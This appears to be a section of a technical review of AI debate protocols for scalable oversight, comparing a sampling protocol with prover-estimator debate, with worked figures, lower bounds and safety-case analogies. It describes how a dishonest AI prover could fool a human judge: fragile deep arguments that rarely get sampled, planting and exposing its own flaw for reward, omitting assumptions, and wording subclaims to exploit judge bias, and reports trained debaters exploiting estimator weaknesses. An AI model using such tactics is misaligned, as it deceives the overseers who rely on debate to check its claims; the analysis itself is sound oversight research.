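The opponent tests one decomposition at a time, so a prover can pass every test with an argument that is very fragile as a whole. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has five levels. A claim that depends on four subclaims, all of which must hold, has a fractional block sensitivity of exactly 4, so it passes. The prover can divide each of those subclaims into four more in the same way, and continue to the bottom. The finished tree has

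4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

subclaims at the bottom, called leaves, and the claim is true only if every one of them is true. If the prover had listed all 1,024 in one decomposition, its value would have been 1,024 and the prover would have lost immediately.

Now suppose exactly one leaf is false. The four weights in each decomposition are equal, so the opponent has a 1/4 chance of picking each subclaim. The chance of reaching the false leaf after five rounds is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Otherwise, the prover passes the stability test in every round and wins with a false claim.

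If the claim is false, a single run has at least a small, known chance of exposing it. This guarantee matters because the prover can't lower the chance below that minimum. But passing one run doesn't show that the claim is probably true, or even that the whole argument is stable, and a judge who concludes from one debate that the claim has survived a hard test would be making a serious mistake.

The chance builds up if the debaters repeat the debate with fresh random picks. The chance of missing the false claim in *n* runs is at most (1 − ρ⁻ᵈ)ⁿ, so the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of catching it is about three times ρ^d. For the tree with 1,024 leaves, this comes to about 3,070 runs. Here are the requirements for some other limits and depths:

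| Limit ρ | Levels | Guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 in 243 | 727 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 12,270 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 10 to admit more arguments therefore requires almost 100 times as many runs at five levels. A limit of 2 needs far fewer runs, but then even a conjunction of three subclaims fails.

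A debate also needs enough levels to reach subclaims that the judge can settle. The prover who claims that a product of two large primes is prime could divide the possible factors into four intervals instead of ten, and each decomposition would then pass with ρ at 4. But after five rounds, each interval would still contain about a thousandth of the numbers up to *N*, far too many for a person to check. For an *N* with 2,048 binary digits, a common size in RSA, it would take about a thousand rounds to get down to single numbers. The theory assumes that the judge can settle every leaf. Anyone running the protocol therefore needs a rule for leaves that the judge can't settle, such as counting them against the prover, which would defeat this argument.

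In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) assume that the whole tree is stable, rather than each decomposition, and they don't use an opponent. They call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a small fraction ε of the judge's answers change. A checker can then verify the output with a number of questions to the judge that is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The conjunction of 1,024 leaves isn't robust in this sense, because changing one answer changes its output.

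Their method requires a complete description of the computation at the start. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the prover writes only the parts of the tree that the debate visits, which allows debate about an argument too large to write out. The opponent therefore never sees enough of the tree to calculate its overall value and has to rely on the upper bound ρ^d.

Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes by the judges, but it doesn't make a single false leaf easier to find. If three people answer each of the 1,024 leaf questions, the prover needs only two false answers out of 3,072 to support its claim. Checking one answer at random may then have only a 1 in 1,536 chance of finding a false one, down from 1 in 1,024 with one answer per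 question.

### What the repetition costs and saves

Each run ends with one question to the judge, so 3,070 runs require about 3,070 human judgements. Checking every leaf of the 1,024-leaf tree would take only about a third as many.

Sampling pays off when the tree is wide but each decomposition is stable. If every claim in a five-level tree rests on 99 subclaims, the tree has

99⁵ ≈ 9.5 billion

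leaves. When 66 of the 99 hold at every step, each decomposition has a value below 4, so 3,070 runs are again enough. That is about three million times fewer judgements than checking every leaf. An exhaustive checker could save some effort by confirming only a bare majority of 50 at each step, but that would still leave 50⁵, or about 312 million, leaves to check.

The debaters' effort matters too. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, could reduce the judge's work on such a tree to a single question. But the debaters would have to go through the whole tree, which takes billions of steps in this example. In the sampling protocol, an honest prover gives 495 answers per run, or about 1.5 million over 3,070 runs if it reuses none of them.

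Repetition also creates a problem that the proofs leave out, because they treat the judge's answer at every leaf as correct. Suppose a judge wrongly contradicts a true leaf 1% of the time. Over 3,070 runs, an honest prover with a true claim would lose about 31 times. A dishonest prover with one false leaf would lose only about three more times. If a single loss were enough to reject a claim, almost every true claim would be rejected.

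A tester can reduce this problem by rechecking the leaves at which the prover loses. There are only a few dozen of them, so several people can check each one carefully. This would overturn most of an honest prover's losses, but not a dishonest prover's loss at the false leaf. Rechecking works only if the judges' mistakes are mostly careless, because if a question misleads nearly everyone, more judges will repeat the same mistake.

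The number of runs also matters for training. A prover that gives a true answer with a stable argument wins every run, while one that gives a false answer in the 1,024-leaf form wins 99.9% of single runs. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that a debater can do no better by departing from it, whatever the other side does. However, they count the opponent's chance of winning over many repetitions. If training scored each question on one run, it would reward the true answer very little more than the false one, and the difference of 0.1 percentage points could easily be lost in noise.

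However, the guarantee applies to each question separately, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. A tester who cares about a particular claim can repeat the debate on it until the chance of having missed a lie is small enough.

### Why a cleverer checker cannot do much better

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no better way of choosing questions could avoid the factor of ρ^d. They combine the judge and an honest opponent into a single *checker*, which sees the whole tree in advance, chooses each question after receiving the earlier answers, and can communicate with the prover without limit. They limit only the number of questions it can put to the oracle.

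If every decomposition in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers, a checker that wants to be right with probability 1 − δ, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least

(1 − 2δ) ρ^d

questions. For 95% reliability with ρ at 4 and five levels, this is 0.9 × 1,024, or 922 questions. The protocol needs about 3,070, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor of 3.3 for this tree. Part of that difference arises because the opponent picks afresh in every run and often lands on a leaf that the judge has already checked. If the prover had to commit to one tree, a checker who never repeated a leaf would need 973 questions for a 95% chance of finding the false one.

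The proof compares two situations that the checker can hardly tell apart. Take the tree with 1,024 necessary leaves and a checker that asks at most 100 questions:

1. Suppose every leaf is true. The checker may favor some leaves over others, but its chances of asking about each of the 1,024 leaves add up to at most 100.
2. At least one leaf must therefore have a chance of no more than 100/1,024, or 9.8%, of being among the questions.
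3. Now suppose that this leaf is false and all the others are still true. The claim is false, but the prover says exactly what it said before.
4. The checker hears the same answers as before unless it asks about that leaf. At least 90.2% of the time, it therefore reaches the same verdict about a false claim as it did about the true one.

In a general tree, a sensitive block of leaves takes the place of the single false leaf. The proof finds this block using the weights from the first linear program. If a sensitive block is picked at random in proportion to those weights, each leaf has at most a 1/ρ^d chance of belonging to it. A checker that asks *m* questions therefore asks at most m/ρ^d of them inside the block on average. For at least one block, the number is no higher than this average, and the proof makes the answers in that block false. The multiplication described in the previous section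 gives the step from single decompositions to a tree with a value of at least ρ^d.

This bound explains why it matters so much that the opponent doesn't know which leaf is false. If he knew, he could point to it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes debates of that kind, in which both debaters have unlimited computing power. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the step's location, its stated result and its two inputs, which take up at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate for a calculation with *s* steps.

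A conjunction of 1,024 leaves takes 1,023 steps that each combine two values, so the judge would have to read about 13 bits. The sampling protocol needs thousands of runs for the same tree because its opponent may have no practical way of finding the error. Which case a real AI opponent is closer to will depend on the subject. Where it can often find errors, it should point to them and use random sampling only when its search fails, since nothing requires it to ignore what it knows.

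One of the two main assumptions behind the lower bound, mentioned earlier in connection with copying, is that all the leaf questions are different. Real arguments tend to reuse facts, so a checker who notices the repetition may need to do less work than ρ^d.

The other assumption is that the checker can learn about a leaf only by asking the oracle about it. In the primality example, this excludes the Miller-Rabin test. The leaves of that tree are statements about which intervals contain a factor of *N*, and by the lower bound, a checker who treats them as unrelated questions would have to ask about nearly all of them. The Miller-Rabin test can show that the claim is false without examining any interval, because it uses the arithmetic that connects the leaves' answers.

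Chen and colleagues give another example of what such a connection can achieve, using an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Relatively few values determine such a polynomial, so a prover can't change one answer without changing others. Their checker needs to ask the oracle only one question, though the guarantee covers only provers with realistic computing power. They present this as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict.

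Human judgement is unlikely to follow so neat a formula. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the classical methods could carry over, because they would require something like the source code of a person's judgement. They leave open the possibility that a weaker assumption could still help. For example, people's answers to similar questions are usually related, though nobody has shown that the relation is reliable enough to replace asking them.

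The paper's introduction describes the result as a limit for the best decomposition of a claim. The theorem is a little narrower, since it only covers checkers who have to work from one given tree. A prover who finds a different argument for the same claim, with a lower value or fewer levels, can reduce the work for everyone.

### The lack of experiments

No experiment appears to have tested this protocol. Li and colleagues report only theorems, and most experiments on debate have used formats without a stability test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, two AI debaters defend opposing statements for three rounds and try to persuade a judge. Neither has to list subclaims under an agreed rule, so an opponent could not calculate fractional block sensitivity.

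The closest test is of prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long passages of text, with larger models in place of the human judge. They report that the models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator, or into exchanges that conveyed little information, rather than into truthful reasoning.

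Guan and Hou argue that the cause was a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, not just the models' size. Their experiment offers limited support for this, because such small models struggled with the task itself. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also compared their system with a simpler debate in which a challenger, not the prover, chose the subclaim to examine next. That is closer to the sampling protocol, but the challenger chose based on where it believed the flaw was, and nobody tested the decomposition first.

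An estimator's failure to learn good probabilities doesn't directly imply that this protocol would fail, since the opponent only has to solve a linear program and pick a subclaim at random. The prover's performance is harder to predict, because it has to find decompositions that stay within the limit and answer all of their subclaims. No one has measured how often current AI systems can do this for true claims of practical interest.

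## Protecting the judge when the decomposition is unstable

The sampling protocol rejects decompositions that are too sensitive, so someone has to calculate their sensitivity. Prover-estimator debate does not require this calculation. The designer chooses a value of ρ in advance, but only to set the size of the rewards. Under certain assumptions, the estimator can stop a dishonest prover from profiting, however unstable the prover's decomposition is.

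### How the rewards work

In most recursive debates, the opponent picks the subclaim to contest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this choice to the prover and ask the opponent only for probabilities. In the July 2026 version, the prover answers the question and the estimator states the probability that the claim is true. Each round then has six steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
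2. The prover divides the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator states a joint distribution over the answers, which is a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from this distribution. The aggregation rule turns it into an answer to the current claim, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.
5. If the prover said "too low", it receives this number minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the round's stake. If it said "too high", it receives the negative of that amount. If it said "about right", it receives nothing.
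6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round, and the estimator's marginal probability for that subclaim carries over.

After *d* rounds, the prover says whether the estimate for the last subclaim is too low or too high, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw. The game is zero-sum between the prover and the estimator.

The stake is 1 when the judge answers, and each earlier round's stake is 1/ρ times the next round's. At the start, the random process draws an answer using the estimator's first probability, and the prover also earns a small reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if its own answer matches.

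### One false subclaim that nobody can find

Suppose a prover claims that a rewritten program works and supports this with ten subclaims, that each of its ten functions is correct. The program works only if all ten subclaims are true. Both debaters know that exactly one function is faulty, but neither can tell which.

The estimator doesn't have to guess. It gives the claim a probability of 0, and then states that exactly one function is faulty, with a 1/10 chance for each. Every subclaim therefore has a probability of 0.9. If ρ is 4 and the judge checks the chosen function directly, the prover gains nothing on average:

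- The starting reward is 1/16. The random answer is always "false" and the prover said "true", so the prover misses a reward that an honest answer would have earned.
- The stake in the only round is 1/4. Every combination in the estimator's distribution contains a faulty function, so the rule always gives "false", which agrees with the earlier probability of 0.
- The stake for the judge's answer is 1. If the prover says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero.

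If each subclaim splits into ten more, the estimator's error on an individual subclaim is typically only about 1/100.

The example also shows why the estimator has to provide a joint distribution. If it gave each function an independent 0.9 chance of being correct, all ten would be correct in 35% of the draws. A prover that expected this could say in advance that the estimate of 0 was too low and earn 0.35 × 1/4, or about 0.087, which is more than the 0.0625 it would earn by telling the truth.

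### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem assumes that, on all but a share γ of questions, the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it might offer, and that its decompositions are ρ-stable on all but a share γ of questions. An honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on all but a share 2γ of questions, however powerful the estimator is.

The soundness theorem applies to every prover strategy. For each one there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average payoff over all questions to at most

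P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η allows for the estimator's imperfections, and a smaller η requires a larger estimator. This theorem assumes nothing about stability or about whether anyone can answer the subclaims.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, a prover that always gives the right answer with a stable argument earns at least 1/4,096 per question. A prover that is wrong on a fifth of the questions earns at most 0.8/4,096 plus η. The first prover therefore earns more as long as η is well below 1/4,096.

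Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from these two results a limit on how often a trained prover can be wrong. If η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and both debaters play close enough to their best strategies, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε is 1%.

This requires that the prover lack a stable decomposition on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, which is about 2.4 in a million here. The same limit applies to questions on which it can't answer its own subclaims. The proof needs limits this small because an honest prover could lose up to 1 from a single failure, or 4,096 times what it earns on an ordinary question.

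### Why only honest provers need stability

An estimator can also be dishonest, and an unstable decomposition makes its dishonesty harder to detect. Suppose a claim is true and rests on five levels of ten necessary subclaims each, so the tree has 100,000 leaves, all of them true. A dishonest estimator behaves as if exactly one leaf were false and each were equally likely to be the false one. It gives the claim a probability of 0, each subclaim at the first level 0.9, each at the second level 0.99, and so on down to 0.99999 for each leaf.

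These numbers are consistent at every level, so the honest prover earns nothing until the judge answers. It then earns 0.00001, because the judge confirms a leaf that the estimator had put at 0.99999. If the designer had set ρ to 4, an honest prover with a stable argument would have earned at least 1/4,096, or about 24 times as much.

An honest estimator would state exactly the same probabilities about a false claim with one hidden error. The protocol can barely tell the two cases apart, and it protects the judge by giving the prover almost nothing in either. (Barnes objects that many true claims may have only fragile arguments.)

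If every decomposition is ρ-stable with ρ = 4, the estimator can't spread its error so thinly. To move a true claim's probability from 1 to 0, it has to be wrong by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, and the honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error. The error can shrink to 1/16 at the next level and to 1/1,024 after five levels, but the stakes grow by a factor of 4 per round, which exactly offsets the smaller error.

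If the estimator starts telling the truth partway through, the new probabilities contradict the old ones and the prover gains at least 1/1,024. If the estimator lies to the end, it loses at least the same amount because of the judge's answer. Lying lets it avoid only the starting reward of 1/4,096.

Stability therefore stops a dishonest estimator from gradually weakening an honest prover's case. When the prover is dishonest, the estimator needs only probabilities that the prover can't exploit, and doesn't have to show that the decomposition is unstable.

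### How the proof constructs an estimator

To prove that such probabilities exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator from the prover. They fix the prover's strategy and start with an estimator that gives all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. They then look for a *test*, a short calculation that can consult the prover and whose average result on the correct answers differs from its average on answers drawn from the estimator's distribution.

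For example, a test could check the subclaims that the prover calls overestimated. If the estimator gives them a probability of 0.9 but only 60% are true, the prover can exploit the gap. The construction shifts the estimator's probabilities slightly to reduce the gap, then searches for another test.

Each shift is one step of *online gradient descent*, a standard method for correcting errors one at a time. A known bound on this method implies that the shifts end after a number of steps proportional to 2^q/δ², where δ is the smallest gap that counts. The prover's reward is itself the result of such a test, so once no test shows a gap of δ or more, the prover's average gain in each round after the starting reward is below 2δ.

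Nobody could carry out this procedure on a hard question, because measuring the gaps requires the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it "cannot be run" and use it only to show that an estimator of limited size exists. An estimator that already had the list of shifts could apply them to a new question without knowing the correct answers, but training would have to find such an estimator some other way.

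### The cost of the estimator

The theorem limits the estimator's size to a constant multiple of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where *n* is the length of the question. Each unit of this size may include a call to the prover. The factor 2^(3q) comes from working with every combination of answers. One factor of 2^q comes from the number of shifts, another from calculating each shift for every combination, and a third from writing out the whole distribution.

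Each additional subclaim in a decomposition multiplies 2^(3q) by eight. That value is 512 with three subclaims, about 1.07 billion with ten, and about 2.5 × 10^89 for the literature review with 99 papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat *q* as a small constant. This is awkward because a claim often gets its stability from many separate pieces of evidence, and listing them all in one decomposition makes *q* large.

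The other factors matter too. With ten subclaims, five levels, ρ at 4 and ε at 1%, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10^22 before multiplying by *n* and the constant, while the full tree has only 100,000 leaves. By this bound, adding a sixth level would multiply the estimator's work by about 23 and the number of leaves by 10. In deeper trees the factor per level falls towards ρ², which is 16 here, so adding levels eventually reduces the estimator's work relative to the number of leaves only if ρ² is less than *q*.

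These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might estimate well with far less computation. Each debate also needs only one human judgement, which may justify a great deal of machine time. But for decompositions of ordinary width, the theorem gives little reason to expect that a computationally feasible estimator exists.

### Guarantees on average

The soundness theorem limits the prover's average payoff over a distribution of questions. With ε at 1%, a prover can be wrong on almost 5% of the questions, and the theorem doesn't restrict which ones. The prover could be wrong on every question about one subject, if that subject is rare enough.

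Repeating the debate on one question doesn't remove this problem. The estimator's probabilities may be right on average across thousands of programs but badly wrong about one of them, and new random draws from the same probabilities would repeat the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a designer can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, which should fall below a known threshold if the prover is often wrong. This works only if the estimator is good, because a weak estimator also gives the prover a high payoff. A tester should therefore treat an average far above 1/ρ^(d+1) as a warning that the prover has found something to exploit.

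### A prover that commits first

The soundness theorem guarantees that for every prover there is an estimator that works against it, but different provers may require different estimators. Game theorists call the corresponding solution a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. If the prover later changes its strategy, the old estimator may no longer protect the judge.

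Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Guan and Hou updated it five times per prover update in the small experiment described in the previous section. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear improvement.

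In one respect, Guan and Hou's estimator had an easier task than the theory assumes, because it learned directly from truth labels from larger models. On questions beyond human judgement, the judge would supply an answer only for the last subclaim. But the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, so the estimator may have had little to learn. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

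Theoretical results also give reason to doubt that training will find the right strategies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. They construct cases in which competing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

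They also show that in some of their cases, each additional wrong verdict can lead to several more wrong answers, even from the best possible learner. They study a simpler form of debate in which nobody states probabilities, so these results don't transfer directly. But the results do show that competitive training may be unable to find a good strategy even when one exists.

### A prover that knows where the flaw is

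The ten-function example works only if neither debater knows which function is faulty. If the prover planted the fault itself, it can pick that function, say that the estimate of 0.9 is too high, and score 0.9 when the judge finds the fault. An honest answer to the original question would have scored 0.0625. The prover gains by exposing its own false subclaim because the rules reward it for finding the estimator's errors, not for defending its answer.

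A reader called Gurkenglas raised this case in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). The post describes the 2025 version of the protocol, which uses the earlier definition of stability, but the question applies to both versions. Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to have the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same model or similar models.

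Gurkenglas answered that there might be good reasons to assume the prover can't hide a flaw, but the assumption didn't appear anywhere. Irving agreed that they hadn't stated it explicitly. He expects that the prover can't hide things from the estimator if the estimator can see the prover's thoughts or context and the two models are similar. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects there to be arguments that the estimator can't defend against. He wrote that any result of this kind needs some form of the rule that "B knows what A knows".

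The theorem implements this rule by letting the estimator call the prover at every step of its calculation. Two copies of one model satisfy the rule only partly, because the prover may have written the program using reasoning that the estimator can't see. A designer should at least give the estimator the prover's full context and working notes, though this may not be enough if the notes omit information the prover has.

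Chen and colleagues criticize debate more broadly. They think its requirements may be unrealistic, because it needs two models with equal computational abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with systematic biases. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it could look for ones on which a biased judge's answers contradict each other. The estimator would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict itself, and would lose either way. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem and pointed out that biased answers could make the result unsafe even if someone checked the whole tree.

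### Comparison with the sampling protocol

Li and colleagues designed the sampling protocol to handle the same class of stable problems with stronger guarantees. The two compare as follows:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A prover that often lies earns less on average over many questions | One run catches any particular false claim with a chance of at least 1/ρ^d |
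| Equilibrium | Stackelberg: the prover commits first and the estimator responds | Dominant strategies: honesty is best whatever the other side does |
| What the opponent must do | State probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth | Solve a linear program and pick a subclaim at random |
| Cost | An estimator whose size may grow with 2^(3q)/η²; one human judgement per debate | About 3ρ^d runs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim; one human judgement per run |

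Prover-estimator debate also has a factor of ρ^d, because the difference in payoff between honest and dishonest provers is only about 1/ρ^d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect training to need on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. Those debates can be about different questions, whereas the sampling protocol needs a new set of runs for each claim it checks.

The sampling protocol is better for deciding whether to accept one important claim, because its guarantee covers each claim separately and holds even when the prover knows exactly where the flaw is. Prover-estimator debate could be useful for training on many questions with few human judgements per question, but only if someone can train an estimator that knows what the prover knows.

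## Checking the rule that links the subclaims to the conclusion

Both protocols assume that correct answers to the subclaims settle the claim, and that the judge answers the last question correctly. When either assumption fails, a prover can win with a false claim even if every decomposition is stable.

### How true subclaims can support a false claim

Suppose a prover claims that most trials of a new drug found a benefit. All parties have agreed that such a claim is true if a majority of the listed trials found a benefit. The prover lists the 99 published trials and truthfully reports that 66 of them found one. The fractional block sensitivity is 3.9, so the decomposition stays under a limit of 4. But researchers ran 200 trials in all, and only 10 of the 101 unpublished ones found a benefit, which brings the total to 76 out of 200, or 38%.

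The soundness proof for the sampling protocol requires the prover to have answered at least one subclaim wrongly. This prover answered them all correctly, so the opponent cannot pick a false one, and the prover wins every time even if the tester repeats the debate 3,070 times.

In prover-estimator debate, an invalid rule penalizes the estimator for answering correctly. Suppose that in a one-round debate with ρ at 4, the estimator gives a false claim a probability of 0 and then correctly states that 66 of the published trials found a benefit. The rule returns "true", and the prover collects 1/4 for having said that 0 was too low. The estimator does better by accepting the false claim, because it then loses only the starting reward of 1/16.

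Agreeing on the rule in advance doesn't prevent this, because the rule's validity also depends on what the prover lists. The same majority rule would have been valid for a list of all 200 trials. A rule that rejects hard-to-verify decompositions will also reject some correct ones, but Li and colleagues consider it useful as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

A program can sometimes do this check. If a prover divides the numbers up to *N* into intervals, for example, a program can confirm that the intervals leave no gaps. Nobody can write a similar program for most claims about medicine or software safety, so a person has to check the rule. The count of one human judgement per debate leaves out this work. In a five-round debate, someone has to approve five decompositions before the judge answers the final question. A full tree with four subclaims per claim contains 341 decompositions.

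The judge may also be the wrong person to find the gap, since a list of published trials doesn't include the unpublished ones. A designer could instead require the opponent to describe a specific situation in which every subclaim is true and the claim is false. The judge would then only have to decide whether that situation is realistic, which is easier than thinking of it.

### Listing the link and what it costs

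The prover can repair the argument by adding the missing subclaim that the published trials are representative of all the trials. The new rule requires both that this subclaim is true and that a majority of the trials found a benefit. The opponent can now pick this subclaim and make the prover defend it.

The repair makes the argument more sensitive. Like the key document in the earlier example, the link can overturn the conclusion by itself, so listing it raises the fractional block sensitivity from 3.9 to 4.9. Each further necessary assumption adds another 1. A careful prover might add that nobody counted a trial twice, that every trial tested the same dose, and that "benefit" means the same thing in all of them. The cost builds up as follows if the debate has one round:

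| Assumptions listed | Fractional block sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of picking a wrong answer if the claim is false | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 26%, but only if the unlisted assumptions are true | 11 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 20% | 14 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 15% | 20 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 7% | 41 |

In deeper debates, the number of runs needed depends on how many levels need such assumptions. Suppose a five-level argument lists ten assumptions at the top level and stays within a limit of 4 at each lower level. The guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is then 1 in 14 × 4⁴, or 1 in 3,584, and reaching 95% takes about 10,700 runs instead of 3,070. If every level lists ten assumptions, reaching 95% takes about 1.6 million runs.

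A strict limit therefore discourages provers from stating their assumptions. With ρ at 4, a prover loses immediately by stating even one assumption but passes by leaving it out. Merging all ten assumptions into "the published trials give an accurate picture" brings the value back down to 4.9, but the judge would probably find the merged statement harder to settle.

The judge can save a lot of work by settling the assumptions before the debate begins. Ten extra judgements would then replace thousands of extra runs, and the sensitivity of the rest of the argument would stay at 3.9. This works only for assumptions a person can check directly, such as whether every trial tested the same dose. The others have to go on the list, and the designer has to set a limit that leaves room for them.

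Listing assumptions does not remove the need for judgement altogether, because each added assumption creates a new rule, and someone has to decide whether that rule is valid. At best, the judge can hope for a final step so simple that a mistake in it would be obvious.

### Safety cases and formulas for confidence

Engineers have a similar problem with *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system such as a railway or an oil platform is safe enough to operate. Several researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in the conclusion from confidence in each piece of evidence. These formulas are rules for combining degrees of belief, and they can be invalid too.

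Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They first tried to reproduce the worked example published by each technique's inventors, and succeeded for ten. They then varied the examples, keeping the original weights and formulas where they could, and for nine techniques found results that no sensible engineer would accept.

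Six of the techniques let good evidence for one claim mask missing or contrary evidence for another. In one example, Graydon and Holloway took an argument covering 21 hazards and made the evidence about one of them very poor. The score for how well the evidence supported the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable.

They then merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. Three of the techniques were this sensitive to how an analyst happened to divide the hazards. A prover who wanted to pass would list the hazards separately.

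With fractional block sensitivity, a dishonest debater benefits from the opposite choice. If the system is safe only when engineers have dealt with every hazard, merging 19 of the 21 hazards into one subclaim lowers the value from 21 to 3. A judge can expose either trick by dividing the same evidence into different subclaims and checking whether the verdict changes.

Another example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated two hazards. That reason supports the conclusion only if there are no other hazards. The technique's inventors were 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete, and their formula gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, and the formula still gave 86.4%. Someone with almost no confidence that the list is complete should be far less confident that the system is safe.

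One counterexample shows that a technique can go wrong, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still be accurate on average, but say its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show it. They found little such evidence. They also recommend testing any new technique on the same extreme cases. A judge could do this with any proposed aggregation rule in a few minutes.

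Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method that they say avoids these counterexamples. Each step of an argument can have a *sideclaim*, which states the conditions under which the subclaims support the claim. They write it separately because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. The method multiplies confidence in the sideclaim by confidence in everything else. In the example with two hazards, 90% confidence in the subclaims and 85% in the list give 76.5% confidence in safety. If confidence in the list falls to 0.1%, confidence in safety falls to 0.09%.

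They would not calculate that last figure in practice, because reviewers must first judge the argument logically sound, and nobody could accept a sideclaim with so little support. This order matters for debate too, because a tester who starts with the numbers may never ask whether the argument makes sense.

Their method also shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose a judge is 95% confident in one subclaim and 90% confident in another. Bloomfield and Rushby give different formulas for different reasons why a claim might have two subclaims:

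| How the two subclaims support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| They rule out the same problems in independent ways | 99.5% |
| Each covers a separate half of the possible problems | 92.5% |
| Both must hold, and their errors are independent | 85.5% |
| Both must hold, and their errors may be related in any way | At least 85% |

A prover who persuades the judge to use the first formula when the third is correct reduces the apparent doubt from 14.5% to 0.5% without misstating confidence in either subclaim.

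The first formula requires independent evidence, but judges may not be able to recognize it. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open, as a question for experiments, whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can accurately say if they are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less worried than Graydon and Holloway about how an analyst divides the subclaims. In one of their examples, averaging a subclaim at 95% with one at 50% gives 72.5%. Replacing the 95% subclaim with ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and each smaller piece of evidence should inspire less confidence than the whole. That seems reasonable for an engineer who wants an accurate answer, but a prover may choose an unnatural division because it raises the average.

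### Wording chosen to exploit a judge's bias

Even with a valid rule, an opponent who leads the judge to a false statement gains nothing if the judge believes it.

Charlie Steiner's objection, raised in connection with prover-estimator debate, was about judges who always find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. A prover who knows this can word its subclaims accordingly. For example, such a judge might accept that "it is acceptable for 95% of the records to survive the transfer" but reject "it is acceptable for the transfer to destroy 5% of the records".

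A low average error rate offers little protection against this. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of randomly chosen false statements, and the prover can word a false subclaim in 50 ways. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 92% chance of accepting at least one wording. A prover that has learned to predict the judge will use a wording the judge accepts, so the judge's error rate on the statements the prover selects could be close to 100%.

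Irving replied to Steiner that a biased judge could make the result unsafe even if people evaluated the whole tree, so neither better sampling nor a stricter stability test can fix the problem on its own. Irving thought some protocols might still withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) states the requirement more formally. It treats the judge as a function *H* that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, since people don't always answer the same question the same way. The full checking procedure, *M*, can learn about *H* only by asking it questions. Debate can be safe only if *M*(*H*), the result of running the procedure with this judge, is safe.

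*M* can deal with random errors by asking more often, but only its design can protect against a shared bias. Irving lists design choices such as whether the debaters present counterarguments, when they consult the judge, and how the judges are trained.

A stable argument can withstand some bias. When 66 of 99 trials support the claim, the prover has to get the judge to accept at least 17 false answers to reverse the conclusion, so a bias that affects only a few trials isn't enough. The argument loses this protection if the prover can exploit the same bias in every subclaim, or in a single necessary link.

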